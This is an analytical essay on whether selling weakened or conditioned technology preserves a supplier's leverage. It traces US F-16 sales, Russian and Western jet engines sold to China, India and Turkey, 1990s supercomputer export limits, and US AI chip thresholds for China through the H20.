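In 1990 the United States stopped delivering F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for, because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It kept flying its older F-16s and developed a cheaper fighter, the JF-17, with China. When Washington allowed sales again in 2005, Pakistan bought more F-16s, but it now had a second supplier.

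Turkey is a better example of leverage that worked. It has one of the world's largest F-16 fleets and wanted to buy 40 new aircraft and 79 upgrade kits. American legislators made clear they would block the sale as long as Turkey held up Sweden's entry into NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and the State Department approved the $23 billion sale within days. Later that year Turkey decided to drop the kits and upgrade its old F-16s itself. It was also developing its own fighter, though the first ones needed American engines.

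Turkey faced a small, specific demand and could expect to get its aircraft if it complied. Egypt and Pakistan faced demands that affected their war plans or survival, and preferred to go without. The length of the denial also mattered. Iran had decades to learn to make parts, but a country that runs out of missiles during a war may have only weeks.

### How often arms sales bring influence

Researchers have looked for this pattern across many more cases, though they studied arms supplies in general, not downgraded weapons. In a 1994 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, John Sislin collected American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to change another government's behaviour, and judged that slightly under half had succeeded. That share probably overstates the effect of the supplies, because Washington would not have made demands it expected everyone to refuse,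 and some governments would have done what it asked anyway.

Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li (2011) studied how countries that received American military aid behaved towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. With a few exceptions, countries that received more aid cooperated less, the opposite of what we would expect if aid gave Washington influence. Aid differs from sales because the recipient pays little or nothing. Washington may also send the most aid to partners it already finds difficult. But the result fits the idea of reverse leverage, in which a supplier gives generously to a partner it badly needs, and the partner knows the supplier cannot easily cut it off.

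When Pakistan sought to buy the F-16, Washington thought less advanced technology would be enough for Pakistan's defence and did not want to provoke India. But the United States needed Pakistan to support the Afghan resistance to Soviet troops. Patrick Corbett's *Dilemmas and Decisions in US Security Assistance Policy* (1984) describes how Pakistan held out for the first-line F-16 with the most advanced American electronic warfare equipment. In December 1982, the day before President Zia arrived in Washington, the administration announced that Pakistan would get it.

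## Did selling jet engines stop rivals from building their own?

By about 2010 China had put its own radar and missiles into a fighter based on the Russian Su-27, but it needed roughly another decade before all its new fighters had Chinese engines. Engines are the part of an aircraft that buyers find hardest to replace, so selling them should be the most likely way to preserve dependence. China kept importing engines for decades, but the Chinese state paid to develop a replacement throughout.

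### What a finished engine does not reveal

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, whose spinning blades drive the compressor. The gas is hot enough to melt the first row of blades, so makers blow cooler air through fine channels inside them and coat them with ceramic. They also grow each blade as a single crystal, because ordinary metal slowly pulls apart along the boundaries between its many small crystals.

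A buyer can cut up an engine blade and measure its shape and composition, but the measurements do not show how to cast thousands of blades without scrapping most of them, or how long a copy will last. *Powering Proliferation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, quotes a defence analyst who says that many Chinese engineers and production managers lack the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of experience. Chinese factories also had to import their most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany and Japan.

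Making engines last takes longest to learn, because engineers have to run a part for 3,000 hours to find out that it fails after 3,000 hours. Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. An air force whose engines last a quarter as long needs about four times as many to fly the same number of hours.

China has struggled to build jet engines even when the seller handed over the know-how. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold it the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a British fighter engine. People expected production to start in about ten years, but by Holderness and colleagues' account, the line did not produce domestically made engines until 2013.

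Theft has helped China less with engines than with aircraft. The security company CrowdStrike judged that hacking Western suppliers saved the Chinese planemaker Comac several years of development, according to *COMAC* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on engine exports. Holderness and colleagues found that China had not managed to turn stolen engine secrets into a competitive engine industry.

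### Russian engines in Chinese fighters

Russian sales did not prompt China to develop the WS-10, its counterpart to Russia's AL-31F engine. The AL-31F first reached China in 1992, in Su-27 fighters. StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) reports that the WS-10 had been in development for 30 years, which puts its start at about 1990. StrategyPage is a military news site that rarely names its sources, so its dates are approximate, but other accounts put the start even earlier, in the 1980s.

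Russia's sales helped China develop its own engine. Holderness and colleagues say Chinese engineers drew on the Su-27's technology for the WS-10, and that Russia complained publicly about copied engines as late as 2019. Russia had refused to license production of the AL-31F, according to StrategyPage's *China Wins A Big One* (2010). It sold finished engines but withheld the knowledge of how to make them, much as it had withheld the fighter's radar software.

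Chinese engineers first fitted a WS-10 to a test aircraft in 2001 or 2002. The War Zone's *China's J-15 Naval Fighter Is Now Powered By Locally Made Engines* describes the aircraft as a J-11, the Chinese-built Su-27, with a WS-10 on one side and a Russian AL-31F on the other. If the WS-10 failed, the pilot could still fly home on the Russian engine. By 2010 the WS-10 was good enough for regular service, though probably less reliable than the AL-31F.

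China's imports of Russian AL-31F engines rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011, according to Holderness and colleagues. In 2010 China announced that it was replacing the Russian engine in its own J-10 fighter. Soon afterwards it ordered another 123 of the Russian engines for delivery by 2012, according to StrategyPage's *China Abides* (2014). The J-10 has only one engine, so a failure in flight could mean losing the aircraft, and the air force had good reason to wait for a proven replacement.

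Janes' *Images suggest China has begun fitting indigenous WS10 engine into J-10C fighters* examined later pictures that showed the Chinese engine in the J-10 too. StrategyPage is a little early in saying that all new Chinese fighters were entering service with the WS-10 by 2019. In January 2021 Chan was still reporting that China would replace the Russian engine in its J-20 stealth fighter in future, and the J-15 carrier fighter was among the last to change.

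Importing Russian engines for the J-10 probably slowed the WS-10 somewhat, because the Chinese factory lost orders and the practice that came with them.

On balance, though, the imports seem to have given China time to develop its own engines. StrategyPage reports that China announced $16 billion of investment in engine making in 2013, when it was still importing heavily. If Russia had refused to sell, as Western governments did, China would have had no modern fighter engine to fly with or learn from. The WS-10 might then have got more orders, but the air force would have had fewer modern aircraft to put it in.

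Russia earned money, but there is little sign that it gained influence. Chan's military source said one reason China could not rely on the Russian engine, the AL-31F, was that Russia would sell more of them only if China bought more Su-35 fighters.

A country can stop buying an engine for new aircraft long before it stops needing parts for the old ones. China still needed Russia to keep its older aircraft flying. Mahshie (2022), in *Dependence on Russian Aircraft Engines Could Prompt China to ‘Fix Their … Problem’*, reported experts' warning that up to 40% of Chinese fighters could be affected if Russia could not supply or service engines during its war in Ukraine. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, found that the gap with foreign engines had begun to narrow but that China still relied heavily on Russian imports, including the D-30KP, which powers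 large transports and bombers.

The smaller RD-93, a version of the engine in Russia's MiG-29, powers the JF-17, the fighter that China developed with Pakistan. Russia had to consent before China could pass the engines on to Pakistan, and it did so in 2007 despite Indian lobbying. China's replacement, the WS-13, flew in a JF-17 around 2010, but Pakistan's aircraft have kept the Russian engine. The Chinese air force does not fly the JF-17, so Beijing had less reason to force the change, and Pakistan did not want to be the first customer for an unproven engine.

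### Is the C919's engine weaker than its sisters?

Comac's C919 is a single-aisle airliner that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. According to General Electric (GE), Comac chose the LEAP-1C as the plane's only Western engine in December 2009. CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, makes the LEAP-1C, as well as the LEAP-1A for Airbus and the LEAP-1B for Boeing.

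Many people believe that the LEAP-1C engine was deliberately weakened for export. The page *CFM International LEAP* on Kris Yotam's wiki repeats a claim from unnamed industry sources that the engine leaves out some advanced technology for fear that China would steal it, and that it is closer to an upgraded version of CFM's previous engine.

The published specifications give this claim little support. The figures from CFM International are:

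| Engine | Aircraft | Maximum thrust (pounds) | Fan diameter (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP-1A | Airbus A320neo family | 35,000 | 78 |
| LEAP-1C | Comac C919 | 31,000 | 77 |
| LEAP-1B | Boeing 737 MAX family | 28,000 | 69 |

The LEAP-1C's thrust falls between that of the LEAP-1A and LEAP-1B, in line with the sizes of the aircraft they power. GE Aerospace lists the family's best-known advances among the 1C's features, including woven carbon-fibre fan blades, ceramic parts in the hottest section and lightweight titanium-aluminide turbine blades. EASA (2024), the European aviation safety regulator, covers the 1A and 1C with one type certificate, its approval of a design. The 1C could still contain older alloys or coatings, which would not appear in a brochure.

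Suppliers had a motive to hold back their newest technology. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Aboulafia (2025), an aviation consultant with long experience of the Chinese market, says foreign companies probably offered Comac slightly dated equipment to avoid helping a future competitor, but that there is "no clear proof".

Timing may explain part of any gap. AIN (2010) reported that Comac took the first available version of the engine, with whatever technology CFM could have ready for certification by the end of 2014. The C919 then ran years late and carried its first paying passengers in 2023. The engine could look dated by then even if nobody had weakened it.

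CFM withheld how to make the engine. Aboulafia says that General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, the only companies that build commercial jet engines, all refused to transfer any meaningful design or production technology to China. So China has no joint venture to build jet engines, although Comac pushed suppliers of many other parts to manufacture locally.

### Two arguments over the licence

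General Electric needs an American export licence to supply the LEAP-1C engine to China's Comac. *U.S. Considers Halting Leap-1C Shipments to China's Comac* (Perrett and Broderick) reported that in early 2020 the Trump administration considered not renewing it. Some officials reportedly feared that China would copy the engine. General Electric reportedly replied that Chinese engineers had already had LEAP-1Cs for years, and that the manufacturing was too difficult to imitate. Trump publicly sided with the company, and *US Gives Green Light For LEAP Engine Export to China* (Royce, 2020) reported the new licence that April.

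That December, CSIS's *China's COMAC* made a broader case against a cut-off. It counted only 14 Chinese companies among the C919's 82 main suppliers, and argued that halting American supplies would mildly harm China in the short run and push it further towards self-reliance. In February 2025 Aboulafia similarly advised Washington to preserve its leverage by letting American companies supply Comac, and to be ready to step in if circumstances changed.

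Washington used that leverage three months later, when it suspended engine licences during the dispute over rare earths. FLYING Magazine reported that the suspension covered the LEAP-1C. It lasted about five weeks, until the July deal.

Comac could not simply have replaced the LEAP-1C with another engine. Under the standards China follows, fitting a different engine to a certified airliner is a major design change, and the maker has to prove again that the wings, structure and controls can cope. But Beijing's own restriction was hurting American factories at the same time, so Washington had to restore China's access to the engines, and all it gained in return was relief from that pressure.

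The suspension had a limited effect on production. Comac delivered 15 C919s in 2025, against an initial target of 75 and a revised target of 28, according to ch-aviation, which also blames worker shortages and delays by foreign suppliers. The five-week suspension of licences cannot account for a shortfall of 60 aircraft. After the suspension, Comac began reorganising its supply chains to reduce political risk.

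The United States and Canada were stricter with another Chinese aircraft, the MA700, a 70-seat propeller airliner. They blocked its Pratt & Whitney Canada engine, which Aboulafia says effectively halted the project. The refusal hurt the aircraft maker immediately, whereas he expected a replacement engine to take many years and probably be second-rate. Cutting off engines can badly damage an aircraft programme, but a seller can do it to full effect only once.

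### China's own airliner engine

China has been working on the CJ-1000A, its replacement for the LEAP-1C, since about 2011, only two years after Comac chose the American-French engine. Buying the LEAP-1C therefore did not stop China from developing its own engine. State planners wanted an aviation industry that foreigners could not shut down, which gave them a reason to build one besides any weakness in the import.

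That aim probably delayed the engine by several years. According to Aboulafia, the first version relied heavily on Western suppliers. The developers finished the first engine in December 2017, a year late, and expected airlines to have it by 2020. Chinese officials then recognised that an embargo could stop the engine as easily as the aircraft, so the developers started again on an all-Chinese design that no foreign government could block. The engine reportedly made its first observed flight in March 2023.

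As of December 2026 the engine had passed most of its certification tests. Yu Wenkai (于文凯, 2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* ("The C919 is another step closer to a home-made engine"), cites an industry source who expects certification in 2027 or 2028, followed by test flights on the C919. The Chinese regulator's tests cover high altitude, ice, water and bird strikes, and many took place on the ground. An independent analyst says in Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* that fitting the engine to the C919 will also require redesigning the aircraft's engine controls.

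The suspension seems to have added urgency without changing the date much. In February 2025, before the suspension, Aboulafia said the planned date was 2030 and thought it optimistic. In June 2026, a year after it, ITIF said that mass production could not begin before 2030 and that extensive service was unlikely before the mid-2030s. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for faster certification, according to the South China Morning Post, but a government can't shorten the years of use needed to learn how an engine wears.

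Yu also reports a target of 7% lower fuel use than the LEAP-1C. If the LEAP-1C is about as efficient as the LEAP engines on the newest Airbus and Boeing single-aisle jets, a first-time maker is aiming to beat those engines too. Either the target is very ambitious or it suggests that the LEAP-1C is weaker than the other versions. The programme's missed deadlines make the first explanation more likely.

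Airlines will judge the Chinese engine mainly on fuel and maintenance, because a jet that costs 5% more to run can wipe out their thin profits. Most of China's large airlines are state-owned, so Beijing can make them accept a worse engine, but it has no such power over foreign airlines. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' Zhuhai base, told the *South China Morning Post* that the aim was to secure supply and have more choice, not to replace every imported engine. If Comac ends up with both Chinese and American engines, it will probably keep buying the American ones, but losing them would do it much less harm.

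### Full-strength engines with conditions attached

The United States also sells fighter engines to friendly countries, usually at full power. Buyers need American permission to transfer them to a third country, so Washington can veto exports of any aircraft that uses them.

In 2018 Turkey agreed to supply Pakistan with 30 attack helicopters, but it lost the sale because their engines were partly American and Washington withheld the licences. Pakistan eventually bought Chinese helicopters. Turkey developed its own helicopter engine, which first flew in 2023, and now wants its own fighter engine for the 2030s. Meanwhile, its new fighter, the Kaan, depends on the F110, an American engine that Turkey has assembled for its F-16s since the 1980s. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister said that licences for the Kaan's engines were stuck in the US Congress.

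India has found a substitute harder to build. In 1989 it approved the Kaveri engine for its Tejas light fighter. The Kaveri was too heavy and underpowered, and in 2008 the government separated it from the Tejas, which had been flying on American F404s since 2001. Late F404 deliveries then left new aircraft waiting for engines. In 2025 India announced plans to develop a new engine with Safran and ordered 113 more F404s.

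South Korea assembles the American F414 engine for its KF-21 fighter and hopes to have its own engine by around 2040. In 2015 Washington reportedly stopped South Korea from selling Uzbekistan jet trainers with American F404 engines. South Korean officials present a domestic engine partly as a way to export aircraft without American approval. So in both South Korea and Turkey, the conditions on resale did more to encourage a substitute than any weakness in the engine.

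### How long the substitutes took

The table shows the time from the first import to the first regular use of a domestically made replacement. For the C919, the time starts when the buyer chose the engine.

| Imported engine | Buyer's own engine | First import or choice | Home-made engine in regular use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Spey, China | WS-9 | 1976 | 2013 | 37 |
| Russian AL-31F, China | WS-10 | 1992 | About 2010 in the J-11, early 2020s in all new fighters | 18 to about 30 |
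| Russian RD-93, for the JF-17 | WS-13 | 2003 | Not yet in Pakistan's JF-17s | 23 so far |
| American-French LEAP-1C, China | CJ-1000A | 2009 | 2030 at the earliest | At least 21 |
| American F404, India | Kaveri | 2001 | None | 25 so far |
| American F110, Turkey | New fighter engine | 1987 | Planned for the 2030s | 39 so far |

These gaps do not measure how much the imports delayed the buyers, because the buyers differed in wealth and some started their own engines late. The closest comparison with denial is the WS-15, a more powerful engine that China began developing for its stealth fighter in the late 1990s, without an equivalent import to rely on. According to Holderness and colleagues, it first flew on a J-20 in 2022. The WS-15 took about as long to reach that flight as the WS-10 took to replace an engine that China could buy, although the WS-15 was harder to make.

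Most of the sellers' restrictions limited production, resale or supply rather than weakening the engines. Russia withheld a production licence for the AL-31F and controlled where the RD-93 went. The United States attached conditions to resale and could stop LEAP-1C shipments. The clearest case of a deliberately weaker engine is the one in the F-16/79.

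## What happened when India and China could buy only slower computers?

A supercomputer is easier to replace than a jet engine, because engineers can link many ordinary processors to do the work of one very fast machine. From the 1980s the United States limited the speed of the computers it sold to India and China, and in 2015 it refused some Chinese buyers altogether. Both countries built their own computers, but for many years they built them with imported processors.

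### India asked for one Cray and got another

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The same machine could help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In December 1986, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two countries had tentatively agreed on safeguards after a year of deadlock. Some American officials preferred to sell India an older model. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, replied that India would not retrieve what the Americans were throwing "into the garbage pit". India also considered a Japanese machine, but Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate its supercomputer exports with the United States.

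India had tried to buy the X-MP/24 from Cray Research, the leading supercomputer company. In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell it the weaker X-MP/14. A minister told the Indian parliament that the two models had identical processors and that the X-MP/14 simply had less capacity, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). The first digit in Cray's model numbers gave the number of processors, so India got one processor instead of two.

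The minister added that the two governments would consult regularly so that future sales kept up with advances in technology. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wrote to President Reagan that he hoped the model would be "upgraded quickly" (National Security Archive, 1987). India had accepted a slower computer partly because it expected the limit to rise.

The upgrade did not come quickly. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes a second Cray, built in about 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to stop India using it for weapons, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The $10 million computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where the company used its insides to test spare parts because other customers wanted newer machines.

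*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the first Cray went to a weather centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security until 1994. In 1992 the *Times of India* reported that the centre had turned away engineers who needed urgent calculations for a fighter and a missile. Cray cited the refusal as proof that the safeguards worked, but it also showed Indian defence scientists that they could not rely on an American machine.

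### How good was PARAM?

India developed its own series of computers, PARAM, at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which the government set up in 1988. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says that the United States had denied India a supercomputer, but it omits the Cray X-MP/14 that India received. Business Standard reports that Gandhi asked officials to start the project in 1986–87, before Washington had agreed to sell anything. The difficulty of buying a Cray therefore probably did more to start PARAM than the weakness of the one India received.

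C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, 17 months before India abandoned the second Cray. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. The years of argument over licences may have created that competition, but the final collapse of the sale came too late to have done so.

Crays used a few very fast custom-built processors. C-DAC's PARAM instead linked up to 256 small processors, which C-DAC could buy abroad, and gave each one part of the calculation. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), the project took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. A finished PARAM was far cheaper than a Cray, at about $350,000.

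Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than the most advanced Crays. That figure almost certainly compares theoretical speeds. The 1991 PARAM could in theory perform about a billion operations a second but managed only 100 million to 200 million in practice. Splitting a weather forecast among hundreds of processors is difficult because the weather in each area depends on the weather in neighbouring areas, so processors spend time waiting for each other's results.

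Around 1994 programmers moved some of the weather centre's software from the Cray to PARAM and two other Indian computers. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version, told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the software had been written for a Cray and that PARAM still met the test's requirements. Bhasin had since left C-DAC to work for Cray's new owner, so both men had a stake in the answer. Martin and Raghuram noted that users had to adapt their own programs before they could run them on a PARAM.

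C-DAC had sold about 30 PARAMs by 1996, four of them abroad. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers, still wanted a Cray for high-speed work, and the weather centre reportedly planned to buy a newer Cray. By then the United States had relaxed its rules and Cray was selling in India again. Cray's owner had also hired several of C-DAC's best engineers. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that Indian institutions would neglect their own computers once they had Crays, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

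PARAM mainly replaced imports for buyers who could not get or afford a Cray. C-DAC kept building computers, but it did not take over the top of its home market. In the late 2010s India's earth sciences ministry bought two new Crays as part of a $67 million contract, and Cray described the pair as India's largest supercomputing resource. One went to the weather centre that had received the X-MP/14, according to Scientific Computing World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences deploys new Cray supercomputers*.

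Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Auerbach that India's need to develop its own computer vindicated the American policy. The policy cost India money, delayed it, and left it with a computer, PARAM, that was harder to use. But India could use PARAM in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, and could sell it to countries the United States wanted to keep from building a bomb.

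### One speed limit and four groups of countries

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a general system for computer exports, which took effect in January 1996. Officials used a fixed formula to rate every computer from its design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating measured how fast a machine could run in principle, not how well it would do a particular job.

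The rules divided the world into four tiers, an idea that the United States revived for AI chips in 2025. Officials assigned countries to tiers based on factors such as their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners were in the first tier and needed no licences. Countries in the second tier, including most of Latin America and South-East Asia, needed licences only above 10,000 MTOPS. Those in the fourth, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

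China, India, Russia, Pakistan and Israel were among the 50 countries in the third tier. Their civilian buyers needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and buyers linked to the military or to weapons programmes needed one for computers above 2,000. The table, based mainly on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), shows how the limits for these countries rose. The first two rows are the general limits that applied before the tiers.

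| Announced | Civilian buyers needed a licence above (MTOPS) | Military buyers needed a licence above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between the 1995 and 2002 announcements. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become only about 18 times faster in that time. The limit rose more quickly because officials tied it to the most powerful machine they considered an ordinary commercial product, and manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. The limit of 85,000 MTOPS matched a machine with 32 Pentium III processors, and the limit of 190,000 roughly matched one with 32 of Intel's newer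 Itaniums.

The moving threshold barely restricted what most customers could buy. A Chinese bank could get the same server as an American bank, and only buyers of the most specialised machines were affected by the limit. In 2004 American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China, while licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to about $35 million. The limits therefore gave ordinary Chinese companies little reason to look for a domestic supplier.

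### Were the limits pointless?

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticised the decision to relax the limits. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study that called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS impossible to control because they were already on sale worldwide. GAO found no data or analysis to support this claim, and no official assessment of what countries such as China might do with faster machines. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.

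GAO's second *Export Controls* report (1998) found that American companies had not lost any sales in the third tier to foreign competitors. Japan and Germany restricted similar exports, and domestically made computers were scarce and weak. American officials estimated India's PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India would not let them test it. They put two Chinese series at about 2,500 and believed Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000. China claimed 13,000 for its newest model, but the Americans had not confirmed this.

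Civilian buyers could import machines about three times as powerful as the best confirmed domestic ones. Military buyers could import only machines about as powerful as those their own countries could make, so under the leverage model they had much more reason to support domestic development. The machines built in China and India still contained American processors.

The relaxed rules also left exporters to judge whether a customer was military. The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and IBM's subsidiary for the region pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. An American computer also reached a Chinese military research institute through a Hong Kong distributor and later returned to the United States.

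Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Agencies then had ten days to object. The law also required inspections after delivery, but China did not allow any until 1998. In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were linking slower American computers to get more computing power.

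By January 2001 the administration had concluded that controls on computer hardware were futile because buyers could link slower machines together. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) said there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". The administration set the new limit at 85,000 MTOPS, the computing power that the Pentagon thought relatively unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled machines. Officials proposed to protect specialised military software rather than hardware. They also wanted American companies to stay ahead. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said that exports made up more than half of those companies' sales.

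GAO agreed that the limits did not work. Its *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. But officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that these clusters were harder to operate than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, people had to manage hundreds of jobs by hand. The complaint about PARAM was similar.

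GAO still objected when President Bush raised the limit to 190,000. Officials had justified the change by predicting that ten companies would be selling 32-Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it. GAO also cited the Pentagon's conclusion, in an October 2001 analysis, that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer.

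The official argument was therefore right about ordinary computers but overstated for the fastest ones. A limit could not stop China from getting a lot of computing power, but it could make some kinds of calculation slower and more laborious.

### China built one supercomputer with Intel's chips and another without them

China's National University of Defense Technology built two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, with American processors, and TianHe-2 became the fastest in the world. In February 2015 the US government said it believed China was using both machines in work on nuclear explosives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) imposed a licence requirement on the university and on national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The government said it would review each application individually, but in practice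 these buyers could no longer get advanced processors such as Intel's Xeon Phi, and Washington did not offer them a slower version.

In June 2016 another Chinese computer, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. According to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016), it ran the ranking's standard test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion operations a second), nearly three times as fast as TianHe-2. Each of its 40,960 Chinese-designed processors was about as fast as the latest Xeon Phi.

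China was developing its own processors years before the refusal, so the dates do not support the conclusion that the refusal produced the Chinese chip within 16 months. The chip was the fourth generation of the ShenWei family, which went back to at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). The third generation was already running a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Feldman judged that the refusal probably did not affect TaihuLight's timing, because its designers had already planned to use the new ShenWei chip. China had funded ShenWei for years while it could still buy American processors, much as it funded the WS-10 engine while importing Russian ones.

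The refusal affected TianHe-2 more. Its operators had expected to add new Xeon Phis, which would probably have taken it to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Instead they turned to a Chinese-designed accelerator, a chip that speeds up heavy calculations. Feldman also credits the refusal with a more concerted national effort to make such chips. So the refusal delayed TianHe-2's upgrade and sped up work on a Chinese substitute, while a second Chinese programme that did not need Intel continued.

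TaihuLight ran three scientific programs that were finalists for a major supercomputing prize. But it had slightly less memory than a Japanese computer about one-ninth as fast, and its memory was an older type, so it suited some calculations much better than others.

The United States continued to restrict supplies after China designed its own supercomputer processor. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added TaihuLight's home centre in Wuxi, the company Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai centre that designed the processor to its Entity List. Those restrictions would have had little effect if the Chinese designers no longer needed any foreign software, equipment or factories.

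## How were AI chips weakened for China, and why did the rules keep changing?

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the US government changed the terms on which Chinese companies could get American AI chips at least eight times. At first it tightened them, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just within the limits. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government sometimes loosened the rules and sometimes tightened them, and trade talks and company lobbying seem to explain more of these changes than the chips themselves.

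### What makes an AI chip useful

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a chip combines with the user's input to produce an answer. Computing speed is the number of calculations the chip can do each second. Memory bandwidth is how quickly it can read the parameters from its memory. Link speed is how quickly it can exchange results with other chips, which matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip.

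Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of text and adjusting its parameters. This takes an enormous number of calculations, split among thousands of chips, so computing speed and the links between chips are especially important. Running a trained model to write an answer takes much less arithmetic, but the chips have to read the parameters again for each new word or part of a word, so memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. A chip that is bad for training models can therefore still be good for running them.

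### The first threshold and the chips that fitted under it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first threshold for AI chips sold to China. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip with both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and links carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

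The bureau said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, also announced a broader change of aim, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. American officials had generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). They had repeatedly raised the computer speed limits of the 1990s as technology improved, but now they meant to keep the limit fixed while American chips got faster.

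Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just over the processing limit and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could keep the full computing speed and slow the links. It slowed the A100's links to make the A800, and then those of the much faster H100 to make the H800.

The table compares the server versions of Nvidia's chips for China with those of its standard chips. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications or, for the chips it made only for China, from widely reported specifications. Processing performance is calculated with the official formula.

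| Chip | What it is | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Standard chip | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | A100 for China | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | Standard chip | About 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | H100 for China | About 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | Later chip for China, from the H100's generation | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
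| H200 | Standard chip, which China could buy from 2026 | About 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the H800's link speed as 300 gigabytes per second, but DeepSeek, which trained models on the chip, gave it as 400. Either way, a Chinese developer could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the best one on sale in America.

### The second threshold and the H20

In October 2023 the US government tightened the limit because it had learned that chips with slowed links were nearly as good for training AI as the ones it had restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more.

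The bureau also worried that buyers would combine many small chips, so it added a test called performance density, which divides a chip's processing performance by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a processing performance as low as 1,600 would need a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters could sell some weaker chips after notifying the government, which had 25 days to object. This rule covered chips with a processing performance of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more.

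By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 and H800 for about a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips imported before the change.

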